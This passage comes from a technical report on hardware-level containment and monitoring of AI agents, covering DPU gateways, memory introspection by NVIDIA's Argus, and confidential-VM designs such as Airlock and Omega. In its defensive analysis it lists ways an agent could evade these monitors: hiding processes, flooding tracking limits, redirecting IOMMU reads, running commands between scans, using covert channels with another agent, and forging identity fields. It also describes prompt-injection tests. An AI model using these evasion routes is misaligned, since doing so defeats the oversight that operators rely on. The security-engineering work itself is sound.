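Many customers will have no InfiniBand. NVIDIA says Ethernet is the standard for the AI systems it builds with HPE, and that HPE is adding InfiniBand options for large-scale and sovereign systems. Even where InfiniBand is installed, a database agent would have little reason to use it, though an agent that runs AI training experiments might use it all night.

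Operators need to check Ethernet as well, because WWT says that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4 but also describes ConnectX-9 cards as part of the Ethernet network. Astra, NVIDIA's system for managing these cards, seems to offer a partial answer. NVIDIA says it lets the DPU control the cards' settings without depending on the host's operating system. The DPU can then decide which machines may communicate, even though Tower doesn't read what they send. NVIDIA's description of this second network mentions Open vSwitch, which is Ethernet software, so an operator shouldn't assume the same control over InfiniBand. The simplest fix is to keep servers that run agents off the second network. If an agent needs a connection, the operator can restrict it to a small group of machines, using a management system that the agent can't reach.

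#### Work on other machines

An agent with the right password can log in to another server, submit a job to a computing cluster or rent a new virtual machine. Tower can inspect the request that starts the work, but the resulting traffic leaves through the other machine's network card. Nobody inspects that traffic unless the card has its own monitor, and even then the monitor may attribute the traffic to the cluster's job scheduler rather than to the agent and apply the wrong rules.

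To close this gap, the company needs a monitored card on every machine the agent can use, and a rule that blocks connections to any other machine. Each job also has to include the agent's identity, for example in a signed token that expires when the job ends.

#### Services that act for the agent

Some services continue to act after a single harmless-looking request. For example, the agent might set up an email rule that forwards all new messages to an outside address. Tower could stop this only when the agent creates the rule, because the forwarding happens on the email provider's servers. Model providers can also run tools on their own servers. If a request allows the provider's model to search the web, the search starts in the provider's data centre and never reaches the company's card.

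Tower can refuse requests that switch on such tools if someone has written a rule for each provider's format. The company also has to limit the agent's rights at the service and collect the service's own logs. ServiceNow's AI Passport could help revoke access. NVIDIA says the Passport can cut off an agent across software and hardware within seconds, but it presumably works only for services connected to it.

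#### Servers without the card

NVIDIA says that every computing and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform contains a BlueField-4, but most servers that companies already own don't have one. The October announcement also extends the architecture to desktop machines such as DGX Spark and DGX Station, which NVIDIA does not list as having the card. If the agent and its model share one desktop, there is no network traffic between them to inspect. The architecture can also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but customers should ask whether the rented server has a BlueField-4 and who controls it.

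A company without the card can still run OpenShell and send all traffic through a separate gateway machine. The agent can't disable that machine by taking over the host, but unlike Argus, the machine can't read the host's memory. The company could also use another chip maker's card. Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a gateway on its OCTEON DPU that terminates TLS connections and checks access tokens for MCP, a standard protocol for connecting agents to tools.

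#### Files

Changes to local files may never cross the card. WWT describes a partial remedy, DOCA Vault, which runs on BlueField-4 and checks each request for a file on network storage. If the server has no local disk that the agent can write to, the agent has to use storage that Vault controls. WWT also suggests loading programs from network storage and allowing only listed programs to run, which would make it harder for an agent to run tools it has downloaded. WWT describes Vault as a proof of concept and recommends testing this arrangement away from production systems.

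### A gateway that can read everything

To check the agent's messages, Tower has to be able to read them, including any secrets they contain. An agent often opens a configuration file to find out how a program works, and if the file contains a database password, the password goes to the model in the next prompt. Customer records reach the model the same way. This data is already readable on the host and at the model's end. Tower makes it readable on the card too, along with the secrets of every other agent on that server.

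The key that Tower uses to create certificates is even more sensitive. Anyone who stole it could impersonate the model, or any other site, to every machine that trusts the company's certificate authority. Each card should therefore have its own key, valid for a short time and only for the sites the agent needs. The host should not be able to read the key, and no single administrator should be able to export it.

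If Tower stored every message in full, its log would soon contain many of the company's passwords. It can usually store the decision, the agent's identity and a hash of the message instead, and keep the full text only for requests that it refused or that a classifier flagged. This makes later investigations harder. For example, the invented dates of birth were in ordinary requests that Tower would have allowed, so a hash would not help anyone find them.

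The company could also leave some connections encrypted, such as those to a bank or a medical service. Tower could then check where the agent connects but not what it sends. Or OpenShell could hold the passwords and add them to requests after they leave the sandbox, so they never appear in a prompt. This would keep the passwords in fewer places, but Tower would still receive them with each request.

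Using classifiers and outside security products creates more copies of the decrypted messages. If Tower sends these messages to a classifier on another machine, that machine needs the same protection as the card. In its October announcement, NVIDIA names eleven security companies that are integrating support for the architecture, and a customer should find out which of these companies' products would receive the decrypted messages.

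Tower is also more exposed to the agent than the rest of the card. The agent can't log in to Tower, but it can send it thousands of messages a night, and any of them could exploit a bug, as the malformed message did in the weekend example. An agent that took over Tower this way could read other agents' secrets and approve its own requests. The company therefore has to patch Envoy as quickly as it would an internet-facing server.

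## Reading the host's memory from outside

Traffic inspection misses work that stays inside the server, such as an agent's messages to a small model it has downloaded. But the program that runs the model has to be in the host's memory, along with the operating system's records of every other program. A DPU can read those records directly, a technique researchers call memory introspection.

### From raw bytes to a list of processes

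A network card normally fetches outgoing data from the host's memory without the processor's help, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A monitor on the card can also use DMA to read the kernel's records. No program on the host takes part, so an agent that controls the operating system has no monitoring process to kill.

DMA returns only bytes, so the monitor needs a memory map to interpret them. The map lists where a particular kernel version keeps its records and what each part of a record means.

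The monitor also has to convert addresses. The kernel refers to its records by virtual addresses, but the card has to use physical ones, which are positions in the actual memory. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a monitoring card that did this on the 32-bit Linux PCs of the time. For much of the kernel's memory, the card subtracted a constant, c0000000 in hexadecimal, from the virtual address. For the rest, it needed the kernel's page tables, which record how virtual addresses correspond to physical ones. The card could always find these tables because they were in the part of memory where subtraction worked.

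Here is an invented example, with a much shorter record than Linux really uses. Suppose the map puts the first process record at the virtual address c0500000. The card subtracts the constant and reads these bytes at 00500000:

```
00 10 50 c0   07 02 00 00   62 61 73 68 00
```

According to the map, the first four bytes hold the address of the next record, the next four hold the process's number, and the rest hold its name. PC processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the next record is at c0501000 and the process number is 207 in hexadecimal, or 519. The last bytes spell "bash", a common Linux shell (a program that runs typed commands). The card then reads the record at 00501000 and follows the addresses from record to record until it has the whole list. Real process records also point to the process's open files and network connections.

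### How DOCA Argus works

DOCA Argus is the part of Sentry that reads memory, but it is also a separate product and easier to get hold of. Its launch was in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the download page for NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* lists a package from July 2026. It runs on BlueField-3 as well as BlueField-4, and one card can monitor one server. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

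1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host and looks for a matching memory map. If it has none, it generates one. It then verifies the map, and tries another if the check fails.
2. It reads selected kernel structures by DMA and decodes them into processes, threads, open files and connections.
3. It compares these with policy rules and with an expected profile. Containers that start from the same image (a fixed package of files) should behave alike, so the profile can include the hash of each program and library in the image, its folder and its usual command-line arguments.
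4. It reports anything that matches a rule, either as an event, which is for information, or as an alert, which calls for investigation. It then waits for a delay that the operator has set and scans again.

Suppose the migration agent's image contains Python, a migration script and a database client, but no shell. The agent downloads a copy of bash and starts it. At the next scan, Argus finds a process whose program hash isn't in the profile. It sends a high-severity alert called "Foreign Binary Executed", with the process number, the parent process and the container's name. Renaming the file "python3" wouldn't prevent the alert, because the hash would stay the same.

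Other ways of using a shell produce different messages:

| What the agent does | Message from Argus | Type and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a shell that is not in the image | Foreign Binary Executed | Alert, high |
| Starts a shell from the image with unexpected arguments | Binary Executed Not as Intended | Alert, high |
| Connects a program's input to a remote machine | Reverse Shell Detected | Alert, high |
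| Runs a command in bash | Shell Command Executed | Event, information |
| Clears bash's command history | Shell History Cleared | Alert, high |

Argus could also help with the downloaded model, by reporting an unfamiliar program, the files it loaded and the processor time it used.

This approach suits a model server that does the same thing all day, but it suits agents less well because many of them need a shell. If the profile allows bash with any arguments, Argus won't raise an alert when the agent misuses it. If the profile allows only a few fixed commands, the security team may get several thousand alerts overnight. An agent can also feed new code to a Python process that is already running, without starting a new program. Argus would then have to rely on the files and connections that the process opens.

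The record of shell commands also has gaps. NVIDIA supports only bash, so commands run in another shell don't appear. Bash normally keeps a history only in interactive sessions, but the software that runs an agent's commands often starts a new, non-interactive shell for each one. If Argus takes commands from bash's history, as its message names suggest, it will miss many of them.

An older edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, from November 2025, says that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. That seems too generous. Bash keeps its history in its own memory, not the kernel's. Command lines and file names can contain passwords or customers' names wherever they are stored. Argus's logs therefore need protection, much as Tower's do.

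### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between the bytes a monitor reads and what those bytes mean. It has been a problem for as long as people have monitored computers from outside.

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes an intrusion detector meant to have as much information as one on the host, but to be harder for an intruder to disable. The suspect system runs in a virtual machine and the detector runs outside it. The hypervisor gives the detector access to the virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire, wrote some simple detection policies for it and used them to detect real attacks.

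Livewire had to interpret memory using its designers' knowledge of the operating system's structures, and it faced two risks that Argus also faces. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accepted that an intruder who altered those structures could mislead the detector. They also treated everything the detector read as "tainted", because an intruder could plant malformed data in memory to trigger a bug in the detector.

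A memory map can be wrong without any attack. Suppose a kernel update adds a four-byte field to the invented record, just before the process number. A monitor with the old map would read the new field as the process number and start reading the name at the bytes 07 02. It would report a process with a nonsensical name instead of bash. The older Argus guide tells operators who make a map by hand to make a new one after every kernel update. The current version of Argus can generate its own map while running, and it reports an error if no map fits.

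Deliberate deception is harder to detect, because an agent that controls the kernel can keep the records plausible. It could remove its process from the main list while the kernel keeps running it. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, but an agent that rewrote enough of the kernel could keep its real records somewhere the map doesn't cover. The agent could also start thousands of harmless processes to reach Argus's configurable limits on how many processes, files and threads it tracks. Argus sends only a medium-severity message when this happens, but on a server that runs agents, the security team should probably treat that message as an alarm.

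The agent may also be able to interfere with the reads. Most servers have an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which controls the memory that each card can reach. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* tells operators to set it to pass-through mode, in which cards use physical addresses directly, or to switch it off on servers without virtual machines. But the host's kernel normally controls the IOMMU, so an agent that had taken over the kernel could try to reprogram the IOMMU to block the card's reads or redirect them to a harmless copy of the process list. Blocked reads should cause errors that the security team can notice. Redirected reads would succeed, but a process list that never changed would look odd on a busy server.

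NVIDIA says Argus's detection capabilities "remain intact" if the operating system is compromised. The program on the card may well be intact, but it depends on data that the compromised system can alter. The older guide's claim that Argus is "invisible to attackers" also goes too far. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes a deployment in which the host treats the DPU as a standard network card and cannot access its management software. An agent could still find out that the card is a BlueField, and the IOMMU setting would be another clue.

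To narrow the gap, Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) added code to the software on the main processor so that it sent information about its behaviour to a monitor on an isolated coprocessor. This is sensible for firmware, which a manufacturer can modify in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to the scripts an agent writes during the night.

### What happens between two readings

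Petroni and colleagues built Copilot, a monitor that is a close predecessor of Argus. Copilot ran on a plug-in card with its own processor and reported to an administrator's laptop over a separate cable. It hashed the kernel's code, the code of loaded kernel modules and the system call table, which lists the kernel functions that programs can call. It compared these hashes with earlier ones from a kernel the researchers assumed was clean.

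Petroni and colleagues tested Copilot with 12 rootkits, which are programs that modify a system to hide an intruder. Copilot detected each of them within 30 seconds of installation. They also measured the cost on a web server:

| Time between checks | Loss of web server throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.52% |

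Argus is unlikely to have no overhead at all, although the older Argus guide describes it as "zero-overhead". Argus doesn't use the host's processor, but the card and the processor share memory, and Petroni and colleagues thought competition for memory was a main cause of Copilot's overhead. Modern servers have far more memory bandwidth, so the overhead of Argus is probably small.

Copilot's task was also easier because it checked parts of the kernel that should rarely change, whereas the process list changes constantly. A card can't pause the processor or lock a record while reading it, so it may get part of an old record and part of a new one. Petroni and colleagues doubted that repeated readings would solve this for the process list, which is what Argus reads. Argus has a message for failed data collection, but NVIDIA's guide doesn't give an error rate. A hypervisor can avoid the problem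 by pausing the virtual machine, but this interrupts the work.

A card can also completely miss a process that starts and ends between two readings. If a process starts at a random moment and lasts for a time *d*, and the monitor takes an instant reading every *T*, the chance of catching the process is *d*/*T*, or 100% if *d* is longer than *T*. With one reading per second, a command that lasts a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a reading. If the agent runs 20 such commands, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. So the monitor will probably detect a short command that the agent runs often, but it could easily miss one that runs only once, even if that command deletes a table.

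Petroni and colleagues suggested varying the time between checks so that an intruder can't time a change to fall between them. This helps against an agent that knows the schedule, but it doesn't improve the average odds of catching a short command.

*Vigilare* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes a different approach called snooping, in which the monitor has a hardware connection to the memory bus, the link that carries data between the processor and memory, and checks write operations as they happen. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) compares this design with a monitor modelled on Copilot. The test attack changed the system call table, waited between 10 milliseconds and one second, and then restored it. Over 500 attacks, the snooping monitor caught every one at each duration. The Copilot-style monitor, taking one reading per second, caught at most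 5% of the changes that lasted under 50 milliseconds, as the formula predicts (50/1,000). When it took a reading every 50 milliseconds, it caught far more but reduced the host's performance by 17.5% on average in a memory benchmark. The host was a small embedded system, so the reduction on a server would be different.

Snooping would suit agents, whose commands are often short. But a DPU can't snoop, because it connects to the host as an expansion card and doesn't receive a copy of what the processor writes to memory. Snooping would require a change to the processor or the memory hardware. It also wouldn't remove the semantic gap, since the monitor would still have to identify which addresses matter. Later work has looked for other places to put the monitor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, used a coprocessor that Intel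 already builds into its systems.

#### "Up to 1,000x faster"

NVIDIA says that DOCA detects threats while programs are running "up to 1,000x faster than software-only agentless approaches". "Agentless" here describes security tools that don't install a program on the machine they check, and is unrelated to AI agents.

The announcement doesn't name the tools in the comparison, describe a test or give a detection time in seconds, and the Argus guide has no figures on detection speed either. Without a baseline, the claim could mean very different things. A detection time 1,000 times shorter would be 86 seconds if the other tool scans a server once a day, 3.6 seconds if it scans once an hour, and a millisecond if it reads a virtual machine's memory every second.

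The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a monitor installed on the host. The kernel can notify such a monitor as soon as a process starts, so Argus may well be slower to detect new processes until the agent takes over the host. A useful test would start thousands of processes that run for different lengths of time on a busy server, and report how many Argus detected, how quickly, and with what delay between scans.

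### Memory that the card cannot read

Argus has to be able to read the agent's memory, which a confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent. The processor encrypts the machine's private memory with a key that only the processor holds, which normally shuts out both the host and cards such as the DPU. A DPU that tried to read the list of processes inside the machine would get an error or meaningless bytes. It could still read the host's own records, which would show that the virtual machine was running but not what the agent was doing inside it.

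NVIDIA's Argus guide covers virtual machines and containers but doesn't mention confidential ones. NVIDIA also offers confidential containers, and their *Release Notes* list support for AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which are technologies for confidential virtual machines. A customer who runs an agent in one of these containers should not expect Argus to list the agent's processes.

The choice depends mainly on whom the company distrusts. If it owns its servers and worries about the agent, it can leave the memory readable and use Argus. Livewire and Copilot also leave memory readable. If the company rents servers and doesn't want the cloud provider to read its customer records, it needs memory encryption. Airlock and Proof-of-Guardrail both use protected memory, so they check the agent's requests directly instead of reading memory from outside. Tower could still inspect network traffic from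 a confidential virtual machine if the software inside accepted Tower's certificate.

One possible compromise is to have software inside the confidential virtual machine copy the process list to memory that the machine shares with the outside, where the card can read it. But an agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could falsify the copy. Intel and AMD have also designed extensions that let a confidential virtual machine give an attested device access to its private memory. If that device were a DPU running Argus, the customer would have to trust the card's software, and whoever administers it, with everything the encryption was supposed to hide.

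## Putting the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines

A DPU can't read the memory of a confidential virtual machine, but a supervisor doesn't need to read the agent's memory if every request the agent makes has to pass through the supervisor. The agent must then be unable to tamper with the supervisor, and whether it can depends on where the supervisor runs.

### Who can attack whom

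The supervisor usually runs on the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a careful version of this layout, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine and treats everything inside, including the kernel, as hostile. Each outgoing connection must go to a destination on a permitted list or be approved by a person at the host. The design assumes that the attacker doesn't control the host.

The assumption that a virtual machine can contain an agent looks weaker than it used to. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from GPT 5.6-Cyber's repeated successes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display gave the agent more code to attack.

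The agent and the supervisor can also share one confidential virtual machine. Proof-of-Guardrail does roughly this, and a diagram of a typical protected agent by Forough and colleagues also places the credentials and policy checks inside the agent's boundary. This arrangement keeps out a dishonest cloud provider, but the agent no longer has to escape from a virtual machine to reach its supervisor. A company that worries mainly about the agent may therefore be worse off than with a supervisor on the host.

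With a separate confidential virtual machine for each, the processor keeps the agent away from the supervisor and the host away from both.

| Layout | What an agent in control of its own kernel can do | What someone in control of the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in an ordinary virtual machine, supervisor on the host | Try to escape, and control the supervisor if it succeeds | Control the agent and the supervisor |
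| Both in one confidential virtual machine | Control the supervisor | Delay or stop both |
| One confidential virtual machine each | Send requests to the supervisor | Delay or stop both |

### How Airlock closes the other exits

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, runs the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which firmware below the virtual machines controls which memory each of them can reach, so they don't have to trust the host's hypervisor. *AgenTEE*, an earlier paper from the same group (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), puts this firmware at about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor at about 300,000.

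The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and any subagents. The supervisor's machine contains OpenShell's supervisor, the policies, the credentials, a network interface and a disk. The agent's machine has no network interface or disk of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, and programs in the supervisor's machine operate both.

A virtual machine normally exchanges data with its devices through memory that it shares with the host. An agent working with an intruder on the host could use that memory to get around the supervisor, so Airlock removes it when the machines start:

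1. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a hash of its initial software and names the block of memory they will share.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match the machines that are running.
3. It makes the shared block, 32 MB in the prototype, available to those two machines only.
4. It removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host, and refuses to let it share more.

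The agent can't undo this by taking over its kernel, because the firmware has more privilege than the kernel and never changes a policy after accepting it. The policy also appears in the supervisor's attestation report, so a remote verifier can check that the agent's machine shares memory only with the supervisor's.

The two machines also need to signal each other when a message is waiting. These signals usually go through the host, but Abdollahi and colleagues added 629 lines to the firmware so that it delivers them itself. A signal and its reply took 9.9 microseconds this way, compared with 38.5 through the host.

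### One web request and one file read

Suppose the migration agent wants to check a customer's postcode with an online address service.

1. The agent opens a connection. A small program beside it, called the broker, intercepts the call and passes it to the supervisor through the shared memory.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy. The policy might let the agent look up an address but not submit a new one.
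3. The agent has only a fake access key for the service. The supervisor replaces it with the real one.
4. The supervisor opens the connection from its own network interface and passes the reply back through the shared memory.

The broker runs in the agent's machine, so the agent may be able to take it over and send the supervisor anything. This wouldn't let the agent reach any new destinations, because the supervisor checks every request, whichever program wrote it. The agent also can't connect to other programs in the supervisor's machine, because that machine opens connections to the agent's machine but accepts none from it.

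Next, the agent opens a file of old addresses.

1. The kernel in the agent's machine turns this into a file request and puts it in the shared memory.
2. A program in the supervisor's machine receives the request and asks the policy engine for a decision. The engine has a list of paths, with permission to read or write each one.
3. If the engine agrees, the program reads the file from its own disk, copies the contents into the shared memory and signals the agent's machine.

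The program does not follow links that lead out of the agent's part of the disk, so the agent can't reach the payroll folder by creating a link to it.

The supervisor doesn't see every later use of the file. The agent's kernel can answer repeated reads from a copy of what it has already read, and it sends small changes in batches. Neither behavior lets the agent access a forbidden file, but a log in the supervisor's machine will contain fewer reads and writes than the agent performed.

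The way the engine identifies users is a more serious problem. Each request includes a field for the user account it came from in the agent's machine, and the engine applies that account's rules. The agent's kernel fills in this field, so an agent that controls the kernel could presumably claim to be the machine's administrator and receive the administrator's permissions, which may be wider than its own. It is safest to leave the payroll folder out of the agent's part of the disk, so that no account can access it.

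### Credentials that the agent never holds

Withholding the real key from the agent keeps it out of prompts. It also means that if the agent follows instructions on a malicious web page to publish its access key, it publishes a fake. If the agent finds an unforeseen route to the network that avoids the supervisor, it still can't log in to the company's services, because the real keys are in memory it can't read.

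The agent can still use a credential it never sees. If the network policy allows the agent to delete records through the new database's web interface, the supervisor will attach the real password to each request, and the agent can empty the database. Withholding a credential stops the agent from taking it elsewhere, but the network policy has to limit which requests the agent can make with it.

Some web services can also expose the key by repeating parts of a request in their replies to the agent, for example in an error message, or by redirecting the request to a different site. Abdollahi and colleagues recommend tokens that work only for the holder they were issued to, or public-key credentials, which let the supervisor prove that it has a private key without sending it.

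A supervisor can easily swap a fake key for a real one when the key is text in a web request. But many databases use a login in which the client does a calculation with the password and sends only the result. The supervisor would have to carry out that login itself, so it would need to support each database's protocol. For the company in the example, this could be more work than the rest of the network policy.

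### Why 7%, 33% and 70% are all correct

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the overhead of the second machine with 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents. They ran each task six times with Airlock and six times without it. The agent was OpenClaw, and its model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers. In the runs without Airlock, unmodified OpenShell and the agent shared one confidential virtual machine.

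| Average time per task | One machine | Two machines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

Local system time covers shell commands, file access and the agent program's own processing. Airlock increased it by a third, but it was only 18% of the original total, so the whole task took about 6% longer. Most of the time was spent waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't affect.

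The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for other jobs. An agent that spends half its time on local work, such as compiling software, would take about 17% longer. Faster models would also raise the percentage. If GPT-6.1 Sol had replied twice as fast, the same 5.2 seconds of extra local time would have added about 10%.

The largest loss was in socket throughput (the rate at which two programs can pass data to each other), which was 51–70% lower with Airlock. The baseline was two programs in the same virtual machine, which can exchange data very quickly. Throughput with Airlock was still between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second, while the test computer's network port can carry only 2.5, so the port would limit how fast an agent could download a large file. The loss could matter much more on a server with a 100-gigabit network card.

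Airlock didn't slow down short messages. A 64-byte message and its reply took 30.9 microseconds with Airlock and 35.3 without. At 256 KB, the exchange took more than twice as long with Airlock as without it, but still less than half a millisecond.

File access was mostly within 14% of normal speed, but small writes that a program forces onto the disk one at a time took 2.5 times as long. Databases write this way to avoid losing data in a power failure, so the slowdown would probably be noticeable for an agent that runs a database inside its own virtual machine, but not for the migration agent, whose databases are elsewhere.

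These averages are imprecise because an agent can do the same task differently from run to run. The disk-heavy tasks were 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take 7.7 steps instead of 8.7. In the network-heavy tasks, local time rose by 57%, but the agent also took more steps, and the increase per step was 32%. Across all tasks, the increase per step was 28%, which is probably a better estimate of Airlock's effect than the 33% in the table. Nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct.

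Some of the slowdown may also come from how the researchers divided the computer. In the single machine, the agent and the supervisor shared three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory. With Airlock, the agent's machine got two processors and 2 GB, and could not use the rest when the supervisor was idle.

### Results from a processor that doesn't have the feature

According to Abdollahi and colleagues, no commercial processor with CCA was available when they wrote the paper. They used software that imitates CCA on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board.

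The imitation distorts the timings in both directions. On this board, each interrupt from the network port or the disk goes through the host. Newer hardware should be able to avoid this, so the researchers expect Airlock to be faster on real CCA processors. But the board also lacks the circuits that check which part of the system owns each piece of memory, so the results don't include the time those checks take. It is too early to say whether a server would lose more or less than 7%.

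Tests on the board can show that the software works, but not whether a real chip keeps the two virtual machines apart or how much information leaks through hardware they share, such as processor caches. The paper's security analysis is based on the design and doesn't include a test in which a capable agent tried to break out.

Suitable processors may be close. In November 2025, Bilgin and Stemen (2025) wrote in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor implements CCA and that the first servers were already running in Microsoft's data centres. A year later, Nori (2026) described three families of virtual machines that run on the chip, in a post about its performance on Arm's website. This seems to conflict with the Airlock paper, although half its authors work at Microsoft and it names Cobalt as a suitable platform. The most likely explanation is that a chip can include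 CCA before anyone outside the company can use it. Renting an ordinary virtual machine on a Cobalt 200 would not be enough anyway, because Airlock needs modified firmware that only the cloud provider can install.

Intel and AMD already sell processors that support confidential virtual machines, but Airlock would need changes that require the two companies' cooperation. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel's technology could be adapted and that AMD's would be harder to adapt. They also suggest moving the supervisor's work to a DPU, as NVIDIA does with Sentry. The DPU would then need a protected connection to the agent's confidential virtual machine, and that connection would have to be the agent's only way out.

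### What Airlock doesn't try to stop

Airlock does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, such as tampering with the server's memory chips, or against flaws in the processor or its firmware. It also does not guarantee protection against denial of service, so someone who controls the host could stop the agent and leave the company with a half-finished migration.

Airlock also doesn't cover misuse of permitted services, which matters more for everyday work. For example, it would have let the invented dates of birth through. An agent allowed to upload code to a public website can upload customer records instead, unless the policy inspects the content.

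The last exclusion is hidden channels. Suppose another agent has taken over the host and wants the customer records. The migration agent's machine sometimes has to request the settings of its virtual devices from the host, so the two agents could agree on a code in which the choice or timing of each request stands for a few bits of data. They could also communicate by slowing down hardware that both of them use. Airlock leaves fewer such channels than an ordinary virtual machine does, but it doesn't remove them all. The real passwords would be safe because the migration agent doesn't have them, but any customer record it had read could leak.

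CCA also protects memory but not disks, so someone who controls the host could read the supervisor's disk or replace it with an older copy. The researchers tried adding ShieldFS, which encrypts the disk and detects old copies. Read speed fell from 112 to 14 MB per second, mainly because the board has no encryption hardware, so a server should do much better.

This design relies on the supervisor's virtual machine staying secure. That machine has to process whatever the agent sends, and a bug in its file or network code could give the agent access. The agent would then have the real credentials and could change the policy, although an external ledger would preserve log entries from before the breach.

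### Two related systems

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine. AgenTEE and Airlock both use several confidential virtual machines, but for different purposes. The measured overheads are not directly comparable because each team chose a different baseline.

| System | What it separates | Protection against | Added time | Baseline |
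|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock | An agent and its supervisor | The agent and the host | 7% per task | Both in one confidential virtual machine |
| Omega | Many agents, their supervisor and the model | The cloud operator and other agents | 7% or 36% per turn | Ordinary virtual machines or containers |
| AgenTEE | The agent program, the model and other companies' apps | Each other and the device's operating system | Up to about 5% per query | Ordinary processes |

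#### Omega: many agents in one machine

Omega starts from the premise that confidential virtual machines are hard to run in large numbers. Bodea and colleagues say that one took about 18 seconds to start on their AMD server, and that AMD's technology allows only about 500 on each host. Airlock uses two per agent, so such a host could run only about 250 agents.

Omega instead uses privilege levels that AMD's processors provide within a confidential virtual machine. A small trusted program at the highest level controls access to memory. The supervisor runs at the next level, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. An agent can't read the supervisor's memory and has to ask it for every connection. The model's calculations run on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, so the cloud operator can't read them either. In Airlock's tests, the model ran on OpenAI's servers without this protection.

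In theory, this design fixes the main weakness of keeping the agent and the supervisor in one machine. However, the prototype doesn't include the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. The estimate is plausible, but the barrier between the agent and the supervisor matters most here, and nobody has tested it in this system.

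The rest of the performance results therefore come from a version without that barrier. Omega took 5–20% less time per turn than a system with one confidential virtual machine for each agent, partly because a new agent started in about a tenth of a second. But an agent that took over Omega's shared supervisor would control every agent in the machine, whereas each Airlock supervisor oversees only one.

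Omega's policies can count actions as well as match names. For example, a rule can let an agent buy an item from a shop but limit it to one purchase. The researchers tested such rules against five kinds of attack, in which hidden instructions told the agent to do things like email a file of access keys to a stranger. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one.

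That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew. In one of the five categories, the defence was to ask the user to confirm a bank transfer, so it depends on the user noticing that the amount is wrong. Blocking the attack also didn't fully restore the agent's accuracy. One model, GPT OSS 120B, made the right tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% with the hidden instructions and 81% when the policy was also active.

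Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model. The checks would add a little over three minutes to a job with 5,000 tool calls.

Omega's threat model fits long unattended runs less well than Airlock's. Omega concentrates on a hostile cloud operator. It checks each agent, model and tool before use, but then assumes that they behave as expected and doesn't try to defend against a later takeover. Airlock assumes from the outset that the agent controls its own kernel.

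#### AgenTEE: keeping companies' secrets on a phone

AgenTEE is for agents that run on phones and similar devices. One company may supply the agent program, another the model and a third a banking app that the agent uses. Each wants to stop the others, and the phone's operating system, from copying its work. AgenTEE gives each part its own confidential virtual machine and connects them through protected shared memory, a technique that Airlock later reused.

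It doesn't protect anyone from the agent's actions. The user trusts the phone, the companies want to protect their code and data, and nothing checks whether the agent should be making a particular request. The Airlock paper likewise says its predecessor "does not consider malicious agents".

AgenTEE also had to imitate CCA on a development board, and tested two small models with nine queries each. A simple chatbot using GPT-2 Medium took 93.5 seconds per query when run as ordinary processes, 96.3 seconds in ordinary virtual machines and 98.3 seconds in confidential ones. Of the 5% slowdown, about 3 percentage points came from using virtual machines and about 2 from making them confidential.

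This fills part of a gap in Airlock's evaluation, which had no baseline outside a confidential virtual machine. Adding the two percentages together would be wrong, though, because AgenTEE's agents spent nearly all their time running a model on the board's processor and made little use of files or the network, where Airlock's overhead is highest.

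## Monitoring on the accelerator itself

Airlock's supervisor and NVIDIA's Sentry examine the messages a model receives and sends. The model's calculations between those messages run on the accelerator, where a monitor might detect a harmful plan before the model writes a command. Accelerators already contain small processors that the host can't control, but they protect the model's work and don't supervise it.

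### The security processors inside a GPU

NVIDIA publishes few details of these processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how they work on the H100 GPU by intercepting messages between the chip and its drivers and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. They describe three:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor.
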